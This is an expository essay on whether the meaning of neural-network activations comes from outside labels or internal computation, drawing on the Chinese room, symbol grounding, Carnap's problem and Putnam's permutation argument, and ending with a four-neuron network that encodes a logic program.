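# Where meaning in neural networks comes from: outside labels, internal computation, or both

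## What it takes for a symbol, or a neuron, to mean something

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small calculations arranged in layers. Each calculation is done by a *unit*, also called a neuron by analogy with brain cells, and the number a unit holds at a given moment is its *activation*. Researchers who look inside networks often describe activations in words. For instance, they might call a unit in an image classifier the "cat" unit because its activation is high when the photograph shows a cat and low otherwise. Philosophers have long asked what gives a word or a thought its meaning. The same question applies to the "cat" unit's activation: what would make the name "cat" right or wrong?

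The arithmetic is simple. A unit takes in the activations x₁, …, xₙ of the units before it, multiplies each by a number that belongs to that connection (its *weight*), adds up the products and a constant b, and puts the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 2 and −3 and no constant, the sum is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the activation is also 0.5. If the second input rises to 1, the sum falls to −1 and the activation to zero. In an image classifier, the first activations are the brightness values of the pixels, and the last are scores, one for each category. The weights begin as random numbers. During training, an algorithm runs photographs with known categories through the network, compares the scores with the right answers and adjusts every weight slightly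 in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with every new picture. The list of all activations at one moment is the network's *state*.

Suppose the activation of the "cat" unit also rises for fur hats. The name then looks wrong because of what causes the activation. Suppose instead that the activation rises only for cats, but every weight leading out of the unit is zero, so no later calculation depends on it. One might still say that the unit tracks cats, but it would be hard to say that the network uses that information. Or suppose that every cat in the training photographs lay on a sofa, and the activation is just as high for an empty sofa. The problem here is the training, which did not favor detecting cats over detecting sofas.

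People supply the word attached to each score. The third score stands for cats because the developers keep a text file with "cat" on its third line. If someone swaps "cat" and "dog" in that file, the program prints "dog" under pictures of cats, even though every weight and activation stays the same. The dispute is over whether people also supply the rest of the score's meaning.

Whether a symbol means anything matters a good deal in *neuro-symbolic AI*, which combines neural networks with explicit logic or rules. A network may take a picture as input and output the statement cat(x), from which the rule that every cat is an animal gives animal(x). The rule is useful only if the activation behind cat(x) is actually related to cats. How brains and deep networks manage to combine neural and symbolic processing is one of the great open questions about intelligence, according to Silver and Mitchell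 (2023) in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that people supply all the meaning comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He criticized claims about programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Schank's programs could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never states this, because they had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some people in the field concluded that the machine literally understood the story. Searle called this position strong AI.

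To argue that running a program isn't enough for understanding, Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room. Someone passes him batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching some shapes with others and for handing certain shapes back. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another questions, and the shapes he returns answers. With good enough rules and enough practice, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

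Some researchers at Berkeley replied to Searle that the man is only one part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, and would still understand nothing. Others, at Yale, wanted to put the computer into a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and the man would not know where they came from.

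The robot reply matters most for the "cat" unit, since a classifier does take its input from a camera, and Searle's answer to it is weaker than his answer to the Berkeley group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports a response by the philosopher Jerry Fodor that identifies the gap. A man who shuffles slips of paper may well be the wrong sort of causal link between a symbol and the world, but it does not follow that every causal link is the wrong sort.

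The thought experiment rests on a distinction between two kinds of *intentionality*, the philosophers' word for being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the rain without anyone having to interpret it, which Searle calls original intentionality. A sentence on paper has derived intentionality, because it is about the rain only because somebody reads it that way. Searle holds that computers have only derived intentionality, and that it resides in the minds of the people who program and use them. On this view, the name "cat" is correct because people have agreed on it, as players agree on the label for a jar of beads in a board game.

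Critics have attacked the distinction from two sides. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that all intentionality is derived, including ours. He argues that people ascribe beliefs to each other, to animals and to machines because doing so predicts behaviour, and that there is no further fact behind these ascriptions. Other critics think there is such a fact, and that an interpretation is a guess about it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a photograph of Alan Turing is a photograph of Turing even if the viewer takes him for someone else. If activations are like photographs in this way, a researcher who calls a unit "cat" is proposing a hypothesis that an experiment can refute. Interpretability researchers work as if this were true, but that doesn't prove it, because Dennett can reply that their experiments only show which names are useful.

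Searle also thought that original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious. Dennett accused him of confusing meaning with the awareness of meaning. On causal theories of content, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a system can have meaningful states without being aware of them or knowing that they mean anything. One can ask whether an activation is about cats without asking whether the network experiences anything. Someone who makes consciousness a condition of content has to settle first whether the network is conscious, and the details of its wiring may then hardly matter. Anyone else can look for the activation's meaning in the wiring.

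### A dictionary with no way out

In *The symbol grounding problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's objection into a research problem. He described someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more entries, never to what a word means. The task is hard but perhaps possible for someone who already speaks another language, since people decipher ancient scripts in a similar way, using their own language and their knowledge of the world. It looks impossible for someone with no first language, and a machine that works with symbols alone is in that position. Harnad asked how the interpretation of the symbols could belong to the system itself rather than depend on the meanings in our heads.

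The usual answer to how symbols get their meaning was that they must be connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad thought this hid the difficulty, because finding the right way is almost the whole problem of how minds work. He proposed building the connection from the bottom up, starting with the senses. An *iconic representation* is an analogue copy of what an object projects onto the senses, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. A creature can compare icons to tell two horses apart or judge how alike they are, but it cannot use them to identify what a thing is, because there are too many icons and they blend into one another. Identification requires a *categorical representation*, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things they might be confused with. A name attaches to the categorical representation, and names can then be combined. Someone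 who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra the first time they saw one.

Harnad assigned the categorical step to neural networks. A network would receive icons along with feedback about their names, and would adjust its weights until it found the features that sort them. Following an argument by Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, he held that networks lack a grammar for combining and recombining parts into larger meaningful wholes, so a symbol system had to take over once the names were in place. That part of the proposal is dated, because networks now write fluent prose. That fluency is why people argue over whether the words of language models refer to anything.

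In this scheme, the "cat" unit is a categorical representation if it really sorts cats from everything else. Harnad wrote that an icon of a horse no more means a horse than the image in a camera does. He said an interpretation of a system's symbols must pass two tests. The system must have the formal structure of a symbol system, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols are supposed to refer to. If a system passes both, what it can do fixes the interpretation of its symbols, but this does not guarantee meaning as a person experiences it. Three years later, Harnad (1993) wrote in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* that "Grounding does not equal meaning". He did not claim that grounding solves any philosophical problem, and he called neural networks only a candidate for one component of the answer.

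In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Floridi set the strictest standard in this literature for how much help a system may have while it learns. Under their *zero semantical commitment condition*, the designers may not install any meanings in advance, and no one who already has meanings may upload them later. The system may have sensors, algorithms and the ability to learn, as long as none of these already contains meanings. Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight solutions proposed over the preceding fifteen years and concluded that none met the condition.

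Their argument against Harnad's scheme also applies to the "cat" unit. If people train the network on labelled examples, they choose the examples and the labels, so any grounding that results comes from those people. If the network learns by finding structure in unlabelled inputs, it still needs biases and feature detectors that someone built in, and someone must then check whether the structure it found makes sense.

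The point about supervised training is hard to deny, at least for the choice of categories. But a person who checks a finished network only finds out what is already there. The argument from built-in biases depends on calling those biases semantic. The condition permits computational resources, and it is not obvious whether a bias towards, say, edges and textures would count as semantic or computational. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that nothing can fulfil the condition, including the solution that Taddeo and Floridi later proposed. He may well be right, since children get plenty of help with their words too. The condition is probably too strict as a requirement for meaning, but it is still useful for asking exactly which part of a network's apparent meaning its makers put in, and when.

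### Computing below the level of interpretation

Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary both treat symbols as whole units. Networks mostly work differently, and Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, argued that this difference gives them some protection from Searle's argument. He pointed out that people use the word "symbol" for both the smallest item that a program operates on, which he calls a computational token, and the item that people interpret, which he calls a representation. In a program written in LISP, a programming language of classical AI, the atom ELEPHANT is both. Nothing about the atom itself connects it to elephants, and the program would run the same if APPLE replaced it throughout. In a network, the tokens are single units and connections, while a representation is typically a pattern of activation across many units. The computation is called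 *subsymbolic* because it takes place below the level of representation.

Such a pattern has an inner structure that affects how the network functions, so it is not an arbitrary tag. Chalmers says that if the patterns for elephant and dog were swapped, the network would stop functioning properly, and changing the weights to repair the damage would disturb all the other representations, because they share the same units.

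Renumbering the units in the middle of a network doesn't change any output, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. Every pattern becomes a different list of numbers, but its relations to the other patterns, the inputs and the outputs stay the same. The elephant pattern is less arbitrary than the atom ELEPHANT, but if it is about elephants, that is because of these relations. No one could tell what it stood for from the list of activations alone.

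Searle could reply that the whole system still follows rules blindly, and that no amount of this produces meaning. Chalmers answers that brains also follow rules blindly, since they obey the laws of physics and each neuron responds to its incoming signals regardless of what they are about, yet brains have contents if anything does. He conjectures a more modest principle, that rules for handling tokens never suffice to give those same tokens meaning. This principle would preserve Searle's argument against Schank's programs but leave open whether networks can have meaning.

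Chalmers counts a network that gives each concept a single unit, such as a "cat" unit, as symbolic despite its architecture, because the thing that computes is also the thing that people interpret, as in other symbolic systems. The unit's activation is a single number with no parts, so whatever justifies calling it "cat" has to come from the unit's connections, the pictures they link it to, or the history that shaped those connections.

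A unit's name can be ambiguous in another way. Silver and Mitchell distinguish the neural activity that encodes a symbol (the *symrep*) from the activity that encodes the concept it refers to (the *conrep*). A person's brain produces both when they read the word "peach", and produces the conrep, and perhaps also the symrep, when they see a peach. Similarly, in a network that takes in both text and pictures, a unit that responds to the letters c-a-t and a unit that responds to the sight of the animal could both be named "cat".

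In people the two codes appear at different times. Silver and Mitchell summarise experiments with magnetoencephalography, a method that images brain activity every millisecond. A classifier trained on the recordings can detect whether a written word is long or short about 100 to 150 milliseconds after it appears, but by 300 milliseconds it no longer can. Whether the word names a living thing becomes detectable at 150 to 200 milliseconds, and whether it names something graspable a little later. In slower brain scans the English "house" and the Portuguese "casa" evoke nearly the same activity, so most of what the scans pick up seems to belong to the concept. These findings all rest on labels that the experimenters chose. They show that brain activity goes together with graspability, but not that the brain uses that activity to stand for graspability. Silver and Mitchell assume that deep networks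 encode symbols and concepts in the same distributed way.

### Three answers

The positions on what gives an activation its content fall into three groups.

According to the first group, a mapping from outside fixes meaning. The simplest mapping is a table that somebody writes, such as the developers' text file or the encoding maps that some neuro-symbolic researchers use to assign a statement of logic to each state of a network. But a state can also be related to the outside world without anybody writing the relation down. On a *causal* account, a state is about kiwis if it has the right causal connection to the presence of kiwis. This account has trouble explaining error. If the "cat" unit's activation also rises for a fox at dusk, and its content is whatever makes it rise, then the unit means "cat or fox at dusk" and its response to the fox is not a mistake.

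*Teleosemantics* fixes this by looking at history. The content of a state depends on what evolution, learning or training selected it to do, and a state can fail to do that job. Fred Dretske, whose version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, concluded that a perfect copy of a person, made by chance when lightning struck a swamp, would have no beliefs because it would have no history. He thought the same of most machines. But an artificial system that acquired its states by learning might qualify, and a trained network has at least some claim to such a history. The sofa case remains a problem, because if cats and sofas always appeared together in training, the history does not determine which of them the unit was selected to detect.

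The second answer is that meaning comes from *computational role*, which is what causes an activation and what it causes in turn. The corresponding view in philosophy is *conceptual role semantics*. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) defines it as the view that a representation's meaning is its role in the agent's cognitive life, in perception, thought and decision. That role includes what would have happened if other things had been different. The view works well for words that nobody can define one at a time. Students of Newton's mechanics learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems with them, because none can be defined independently of the others. The view also works well for "and", whose meaning seems to lie in a few inferences, from two statements to their conjunction and from the conjunction back to each. It is also practical to study in networks, because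 researchers can record every weight and activation and change any of them to see what follows, which nobody can do with a brain.

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment challenges a purely internal account of meaning as role. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and behaves like water, has a different chemistry. When a person here and her double there think "water is greenish", the same thing happens in their heads, but arguably they are thinking about different substances. If so, what happens in their heads doesn't determine which substance each is thinking about. Explaining meaning by role also runs into the problem of error. Saul Kripke asked what distinguishes a person who adds 57 and 65 wrongly and gets 5 from a person who means by "+" a function that yields 5 for those numbers. Both give the same answer, and they might also have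 the same dispositions to correct themselves.

*Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) is an early statement of the third answer, that meaning depends on both internal role and relations to the world. In this *two-factor view*, the internal factor is the role a representation plays inside the body, and the external factor, which a causal theory might describe, accounts for reference and truth. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" have the same external factor but different internal ones, while thoughts about water and its Twin Earth counterpart have the same internal factor but different external ones. The philosopher Gilbert Harman prefers a single factor, a role that extends into the world. Block does not consider this a deep disagreement, because either version can include a causal or teleological account of reference.

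Fodor and Ernest LePore asked what connects the two factors, inferential role and truth conditions. Suppose people reason with some sentence exactly as they do with "Water is greenish", yet its truth depends only on whether 3 is prime. What would prevent this? Block replies that nothing in the approach rules this out, and that everybody who believes in both roles and truth conditions faces the question. This is a fair defence of the two-factor view, but it doesn't answer the question, and it is hard to see how one would answer it for sentences in a human head. One can try to answer it for a small network, because someone who has all the weights can work out the complete role of an activation and then count how many different contents would fit that role equally well.

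## Meaning in symbolic logic: interpretations and rules of inference

Logicians have already done this kind of counting for formal languages. The symbols and rules of such a language are few and fully stated, so logicians can prove how far the rules narrow down what the symbols mean. Logic also has a similar dispute over outside labels. On one account, symbols get their meaning from an interpretation that assigns them objects and truth values from outside, while on the other they get it from the rules of inference.

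### Meaning from an interpretation

Take a language with only two basic sentences, p for "it is raining" and q for "the street is wet", and the usual words for combining them. An *interpretation* of this language assigns true or false to p and to q. Truth tables then settle every longer sentence. For instance, "if p then q" is false when p is true and q is false, and true otherwise. There are four interpretations:

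| p | q | if p then q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

A *theory* is a set of sentences, and a *model* of the theory is an interpretation that makes all of them true. The theory that contains only "if p then q" has three models. Adding p leaves only the first row, where q is also true. Premises *entail* a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every model of the premises, so "if p then q" and p together entail q. The logician Alfred Tarski worked out this definition in the 1930s.

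The entailment doesn't depend on p being about rain. If p meant "Tom is a cat" and q meant "Tom is an animal", the truth table would be the same. Logicians want this because it lets them check an argument without knowing its subject, but it also means nobody could work out from the entailments alone that p was about the weather.

In a language that describes objects, an interpretation has more parts. It needs a *domain*, the set of objects under discussion. It assigns an object from the domain to each name, a set of objects to each predicate such as "cat", and a set of ordered pairs to each relation such as "chases". The sentence cat(a) is true if the object assigned to a is in the set assigned to "cat". Whoever writes the interpretation is free to choose different assignments, just as the developers of an image classifier are free to write different category names in its text file. Khlentzos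 (2025), in *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, takes a three-sentence theory about sprinters, in which b and p have the property J and g lacks it. He then lets b, g and p name the numbers 3, 4 and 5 and lets J apply to the odd ones, and all three sentences are still true.

### Meaning from rules

In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen devised *natural deduction*, a system of proof in which each connective has its own introduction and elimination rules. An introduction rule specifies when one may infer a sentence containing the connective, and an elimination rule specifies what one may infer from such a sentence. For "and", the introduction rule allows one to infer "A and B" from A and B taken separately, and the elimination rules allow one to infer A and to infer B from "A and B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof-Theoretic Semantics* quotes Gentzen's remark that the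 introduction rules are, as it were, definitions of the symbols, and that the elimination rules are consequences of those definitions.

Inferentialism is the view that rules of inference give expressions their meaning, and it is closely related to conceptual role semantics. *Inferentialism* (Murzi and Steinberger, 2015) reports that most philosophers treat the logical words as the most important test case for the view. The logical words are also the easiest case. *Compositionality Solves Carnap's Problem* (Bonnay and Westerståhl, 2016) points out that which things are red depends on how the world is, but nobody expects the truth table for "and" to depend on that. If use cannot fix the meaning of "and", it is unlikely to fix the meaning of "cat".

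The philosopher Arthur Prior tried in 1960 to show that rules cannot create a meaning. He invented a connective, "tonk", with an introduction rule like that of "or" and an elimination rule like that of "and":

- From A, infer "A tonk B".
- From "A tonk B", infer B.

Anything now follows from anything:

1. Grass is green. (premise)
2. Grass is green tonk the moon is made of cheese. (from 1, by introduction)
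3. The moon is made of cheese. (from 2, by elimination)

No truth table fits the rules for "tonk". Suppose A is true and B is false. Then "A tonk B" must be true, because it follows from A by the introduction rule, and also false, because B follows from it by the elimination rule. Prior concluded that a connective must have a meaning before anyone can write down correct rules for it.

Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that inferentialists need only restrict which rules can define a connective. He proposed that a new connective must be *conservative*, meaning that adding it must not make any new inference valid among sentences that don't contain it. "And" meets this condition, but "tonk" doesn't, because it allows an inference from the sentence about grass to the sentence about cheese, and neither sentence contains "tonk".

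Belnap's condition excludes tonk. Awkwardly, though, whether a connective meets the condition depends on what else is in the system, as Hjortland and Standefer explain in *Inferentialism, Structure, and Conservativeness*. Their main example is classical negation. Peirce's law, ((A → B) → A) → A, contains no connective except "if … then", but the natural deduction rules for "if … then" are too weak to prove it. Adding the rules for classical "not" makes it provable, so classical negation is illegitimate by Belnap's condition. Some philosophers accept this and give up classical logic. But if one rewrites the proof system so that an inference may have several conclusions, the rules for "if … then" prove Peirce's law on their own, and negation meets the condition.

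Even tonk is harmful only in some logics. The derivation about the moon chains two inferences, and Belnap suspected that tonk would do no damage in a logic that forbids such chaining. Roy Cook built one in 2005, in which a sentence may be true, false, both or neither. *How we learned to stop worrying and love tonk* (Estrada-González and Romero-Rodríguez, 2025) argues that the "neither" isn't needed. Few people will want to reason in such a logic, but it shows that what a connective contributes depends on how the rest of the system chains inferences as well as on the connective's own two rules.

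### Carnap's problem

No meaning fits the rules for tonk, but in *Formalization of Logic* (1943), Rudolf Carnap found that the standard rules fit more than one meaning.

Suppose someone knows all the valid inferences of classical logic but has never seen a truth table. Carnap used *valuations* to investigate what this person could mean by the connectives. A valuation here assigns true or false directly to every sentence, including compound ones. It fits the inferences if none of them leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The ordinary truth tables produce valuations that fit, but the valuation that makes every sentence true, including both p and not-p, also fits.

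A less trivial misfit interpretation counts a sentence as true if it is a theorem of logic and false otherwise. Only theorems follow from theorems, so no valid inference leads from truth to falsity. Neither p nor not-p is a theorem, so both are false, which means the negation of a false sentence can be false. But "p or not-p" is a theorem, so it is true even though both its parts are false. "And" still behaves normally, since "A and B" is a theorem exactly when A and B both are.

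A person who had this valuation in mind would in effect use "true" to mean "provable by logic alone". They would agree with everyone else about every inference from premises to a conclusion, but would mean something different by "or" and "not".

The best-known repair changes the form of inferences. In a *multiple-conclusion* system, an inference is valid if, whenever all its premises are true, at least one of its conclusions is true. From "A or B" one may then infer the list A, B. The theorem valuation violates this rule because it makes "p or not-p" true but neither p nor not-p true. The all-true valuation also fails, because p and not-p together lead to an empty list of conclusions, which has no true member. Alonzo Church, reviewing Carnap's book, called a repair of this sort "a concealed use of semantics". His suspicion is understandable, because a reader of the list A, B has to know that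 one of them being true is enough, and that is very nearly the meaning of "or".

Another repair treats *denial* as an act as basic as assertion, with rules such as "if one has denied A, one may assert not-A". If a denial is correct when the sentence is false, the theorem valuation breaks this rule. It makes both p and not-p false, so one can correctly deny p but cannot correctly assert not-p. Denial also makes it possible to interpret inferences with multiple conclusions without using "or". Hjortland and Standefer describe Greg Restall's proposal that such an inference is valid if one cannot coherently assert all the premises while denying all the conclusions. Critics object that anyone who can deny things already understands "not". This seems less damaging than Church's point, because people can reject a claim without using a sentence that contains "not".

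Murzi and Topey, in *What Is Carnap's Problem and How Can We Solve It?*, keep ordinary inferences but place a stricter requirement on the rules. Some rules start from an inference instead of a sentence. For example, if A leads to a contradiction, one may infer not-A. Murzi and Topey require that any valuation that satisfies the starting inference also satisfy the conclusion. The theorem valuation makes p false, so it satisfies the inference from p to a contradiction, because that inference doesn't go from truth to falsity there. The rule then requires not-p to be true, but not-p is also false, so the theorem valuation violates the rule. James Garson proved that only valuations that obey the classical truth tables meet this requirement for all the rules.

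Bonnay and Westerståhl keep the rules unchanged and restrict the meanings. They assume that at least one sentence is false, which excludes the all-true valuation. They also assume *compositionality*: the truth value of a compound sentence depends only on the connective and the truth values of the parts. The theorem valuation isn't compositional, because it makes both p and "p and not-p" false, but makes the negation of p false and the negation of "p and not-p" true. Compositionality also excludes every other valuation that makes "A or B" true when A and B are both false. Since A and B have the same value, "A or A" must have the same value as "A or B". If "A or B" were true, "A or A" would be true too, and so would A, which follows from "A or A". This contradicts the assumption that A is false.

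Compositionality is a reasonable assumption because it is the best explanation we have of how people learn a language with indefinitely many sentences. Murzi and Topey object that it is still an assumption about meaning, whereas inferentialists claimed that use alone fixes meaning. The objection is fair against a strict inferentialist. The result is more encouraging for anyone who wants to know how much has to come from outside, since compositionality is such a small addition.

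"Every" and "some" are harder, so Bonnay and Westerståhl add the assumption that the meanings of logical words don't depend on which object is which. Del Valle-Inclán (2024), in *Carnap's Problem, Definability and Compositionality*, argues that their solution still fails and proposes a modified one. In his counterexample, each predicate applies to everything or to nothing, so "everything is F" and "something is F" always have the same truth value, and reading "every" as "some" doesn't change these truth values. Murzi and Topey answer that the truth values fit the normal reading equally well, so the case is no evidence of a deviant meaning.

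Even a successful repair determines only a connective's truth table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Constants* gives the example of a connective that means "A or B, and no widows are male". No widow is male, so this connective has the same truth table as "or", but nobody could understand it without knowing about marriage. Some philosophers try to distinguish the two connectives by which inferences a speaker finds compelling without further support. That is a fact about the speaker, which the list of valid inferences doesn't include.

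### Which objects?

Names and predicates do worse than connectives. Suppose the domain contains only Tom, a cat, and Rex, a dog, and Rex chases Tom. The language has two names, a and b, the predicate "cat" and the relation "chases". Now swap the two objects everywhere in the interpretation:

| | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| a names | Tom | Rex |
| b names | Rex | Tom |
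| "cat" applies to | Tom | Rex |
| "chases" holds from | Rex to Tom | Tom to Rex |
| cat(a) | true | true |
| cat(b) | false | false |
| chases(b, a) | true | true |
| chases(a, b) | false | false |

Under the swapped interpretation a names the dog, but "cat" now applies to the dog as well, so cat(a) remains true. Every other sentence in the language also keeps its truth value. The swap applies both to the objects that names stand for and to the sets that predicates stand for, so a name's object is in a predicate's set after the swap exactly if it was before. "And", "or" and "not" depend only on truth values. "Every" and "some" depend only on whether all or any of the objects qualify, and the swap doesn't change that. Adding axioms can't rule out the swapped interpretation, because any sentence that is true on one interpretation is true on the other. With ten objects, each with a name, there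 are 10! = 3,628,800 interpretations that agree on every sentence.

Hilary Putnam applied this *permutation argument* to the whole of human language. If we rearrange the objects that words refer to, so that "cat" applies to cherries, and adjust every other word to match, everything we say keeps its truth value. Putnam was arguing against metaphysical realism, roughly the view that words correspond to a world independent of our minds. *The model theoretic argument*, a short overview, notes that he thought metaphysical realists were committed to the absurd conclusion that reference is wildly indeterminate. He rejected that conclusion himself and blamed their realism for it.

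The obvious reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this was just more theory, because "cats cause uses of 'cat'" is another sentence whose words, including "cause", can be reinterpreted like all the others.

David Lewis isolated and answered Putnam's argument in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He accepted that a few new words can be introduced by description when the older words already refer, as astronomers might name a planet by the disturbance it produces in another's orbit. The argument refutes a global version, on which all words at once refer to whatever makes the total theory true. On causation, Lewis replied that the causal link itself has to hold, which is different from accepting a sentence about the link. This seems right, because if cats cause uses of "cat", they do so whatever anyone takes the word "cause"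 to mean.

Lewis's own constraint favors interpretations in which predicates refer to *natural* classes. The members of a natural class, such as the electrons, resemble each other regardless of how we group things, while other classes are arbitrary collections. The ordinary interpretation is therefore better than one that assigns cherries to "cat" and something very contrived to "purrs". This constraint relies on a substantial metaphysical claim, that classes are real and some are natural in themselves. Van Fraassen, in a later paper also called *Putnam's Paradox*, calls this anti-nominalism.

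Naturalness also doesn't help with Tom and Rex. In the swapped interpretation, "cat" applies to exactly the dogs in the domain, and "chases" holds of exactly the pairs in which one animal *is chased by* the other. Dogs are as natural a class as cats, and being chased is as natural as chasing. The sentence chases(b, a) then reads "Tom is chased by Rex", which is true and ordinary. Lewis's constraint works better in a large world, where a big rearrangement would make most predicates contrived. In a very small or symmetrical system, it may not decide between interpretations.

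### Knowing only the structure

One might claim to know only how objects are related, not what the objects are. Bertrand Russell took this position about the physical world in 1927. He held that we know the structure of the relations among the causes of our perceptions, but not what those relations are. The mathematician Max Newman objected a year later that knowing only this structure amounts to knowing almost nothing.

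Chasing gives Tom and Rex a structure in which one bears a relation to the other, the other doesn't bear it back, and neither bears it to itself. A spoon and a cathedral have the same structure under the relation that holds from the spoon to the cathedral and in no other case. If any set of pairs counts as a relation, then any two things have this structure under some relation. In general, any collection with enough members can carry any structure of that size, so if we claim only that *some* relation gives the things a certain structure, we specify only how many things there are. We can add content by naming the relation, such as chasing or causing, but this adds information beyond structure. Russell admitted in a letter to Newman that the objection was correct.

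Once the relations are given, axioms can sometimes determine the structure of their models. Two models have the same structure, or are *isomorphic*, if one can pair off their objects so that all the relations match. A theory is *categorical* if all its models are isomorphic. Many theories aren't meant to be categorical. William Rapaport gives the example of the axioms for a group, the algebra of a single reversible operation. The integers under addition satisfy these axioms, and so do pairs of integers, which have a different structure.

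Mathematicians want the axioms of arithmetic to be categorical, meaning that all their models are isomorphic. First-order logic, in which "every" and "some" range only over objects, cannot provide this. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, if a first-order theory in an ordinary language has an infinite model, it also has models of other infinite sizes. Richard Dedekind's axioms are categorical because they also quantify over sets of numbers. The proof of this relies on the usual reading of "every set", so a form of Carnap's problem returns. A single first-order sentence can, however, describe a finite structure up to isomorphism if the language has finitely many symbols.

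Even a categorical theory doesn't determine which objects its terms name. If "zero" names 0 and "the next number" means "plus two", the even numbers satisfy all of Dedekind's axioms, and "three" names 6. Categoricity does give each object a definite position in the structure, unless two positions are alike. If Tom and Rex chased each other and the language lacked the word "cat", swapping them would leave every relation unchanged. A relabelling like this is called an *automorphism*. The relations then don't distinguish the swapped objects from each other, let alone connect them to anything outside the structure.

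### Putting both sides inside

All this assumes that symbols and objects belong to separate systems. Rapaport has long argued that this picture makes meaning seem more mysterious than it is. In *Semantics as Syntax*, an article in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017), he defines syntax broadly as the study of the properties and relations of the items in a single system. Semantics relates two systems, the symbols S and the things T that they stand for. If we join S and T into one system U, the links between them become relations among the items of U, so the semantics of S is part of the syntax of U.

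Rapaport illustrates what interpretation adds with a system of marks such as F0(A1) and F3(A1, A2), and rules for producing some marks from others. The system looks meaningless until he explains that F0 is "not", F3 is "if … then", and the whole system is ordinary propositional logic. But the explanation only translates the marks into a notation the reader already knows. One could explain that notation through another system, and so on, but Rapaport thinks the chain ends with a system that one has simply got used to handling.

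He uses the same idea against Searle's Chinese room argument. A person's brain contains some neural activity for the word "hamburger" and other activity that results from seeing hamburgers. A link between the two is therefore internal to the brain, and a computer could have such an internal link too.

This is a good account of how a mapping can belong to a system and not just to its observers, which is what Harnad asked for, but it doesn't answer the permutation argument. If T consists of internal images, U contains no hamburgers, which leaves open what makes them images of hamburgers. If T consists of actual hamburgers, the link is no longer inside the system. Rapaport acknowledges that a word's relation to the things it applies to is a different kind of meaning from its relation to a concept. The internal link explains why the word and the image go together, but the causal process of seeing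 has to connect the image to the food.

These results suggest that a neural network's internal computations may be enough to identify a connective such as "and", if they act as rules of inference and something determines which activations count as true. The computations may also fix a structure, if its relations are ones the network actually computes with. Otherwise Newman's objection applies, and someone could find almost any structure in a large enough set of activations. But the computations cannot fix which objects the activations are about. That has to come from something that would change if the objects were swapped, such as a camera pointed at Tom.

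## A four-neuron network that encodes a logic program

In a proof by natural deduction, a person applies the rules of inference, but a neural network can apply some rules by itself if someone gives it suitable weights. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, describe a four-neuron network that does this, then define what it takes for any network to encode a piece of logic. Because the network has only four neurons, a reader can check by hand which part of the meaning comes from the weights and which from the people who describe the network.

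The network runs a *logic program*, a list of facts and rules. This program has two rules and one fact:

- C if A.
- C if B.
- A.

If A means "it is raining", B means "the sprinkler is on" and C means "the grass is wet", then the program means that the grass is wet if it is raining, that the grass is wet if the sprinkler is on, and that it is raining.

The program runs in steps, starting from any assignment of true and false to the three sentences. Each step computes a new assignment from the old one. A sentence becomes true if it is a fact or if one of its rules had a true condition in the old assignment. Otherwise it becomes false. Suppose A starts out false, and B and C true. A becomes true because it is a fact, B becomes false because no line of the program concludes B, and C stays true because B was true. The next step changes nothing, since C now follows from A. An assignment that a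 step leaves unchanged is a *fixed point*, and this program has only one.

Logic programmers take the fixed point as the program's model by convention. In ordinary logic, the sentences "if A then C", "if B then C" and "A" have a second model, in which A, B and C are all true. Logic programmers reject it because nothing in the program supports B.

### From rules to weights

Three of the neurons have the same names as the sentences, and the fourth is called h. A neuron's new activation is 1 if its weighted sum, including the constant, is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

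| Neuron | Incoming connections | Constant | New activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1 | always 1 |
| B | none | −1 | always 0 |
| h | from A and B, weight 1 each | −1 | 1 if A or B was 1 |
| C | from h, weight 1 | −1 | 1 if h was 1 |

All four neurons update at once, using the previous state. Starting from the same assignment as before, with A at 0 and B and C at 1, the network goes through these states:

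| | A | B | h | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After one update | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After two updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After three updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

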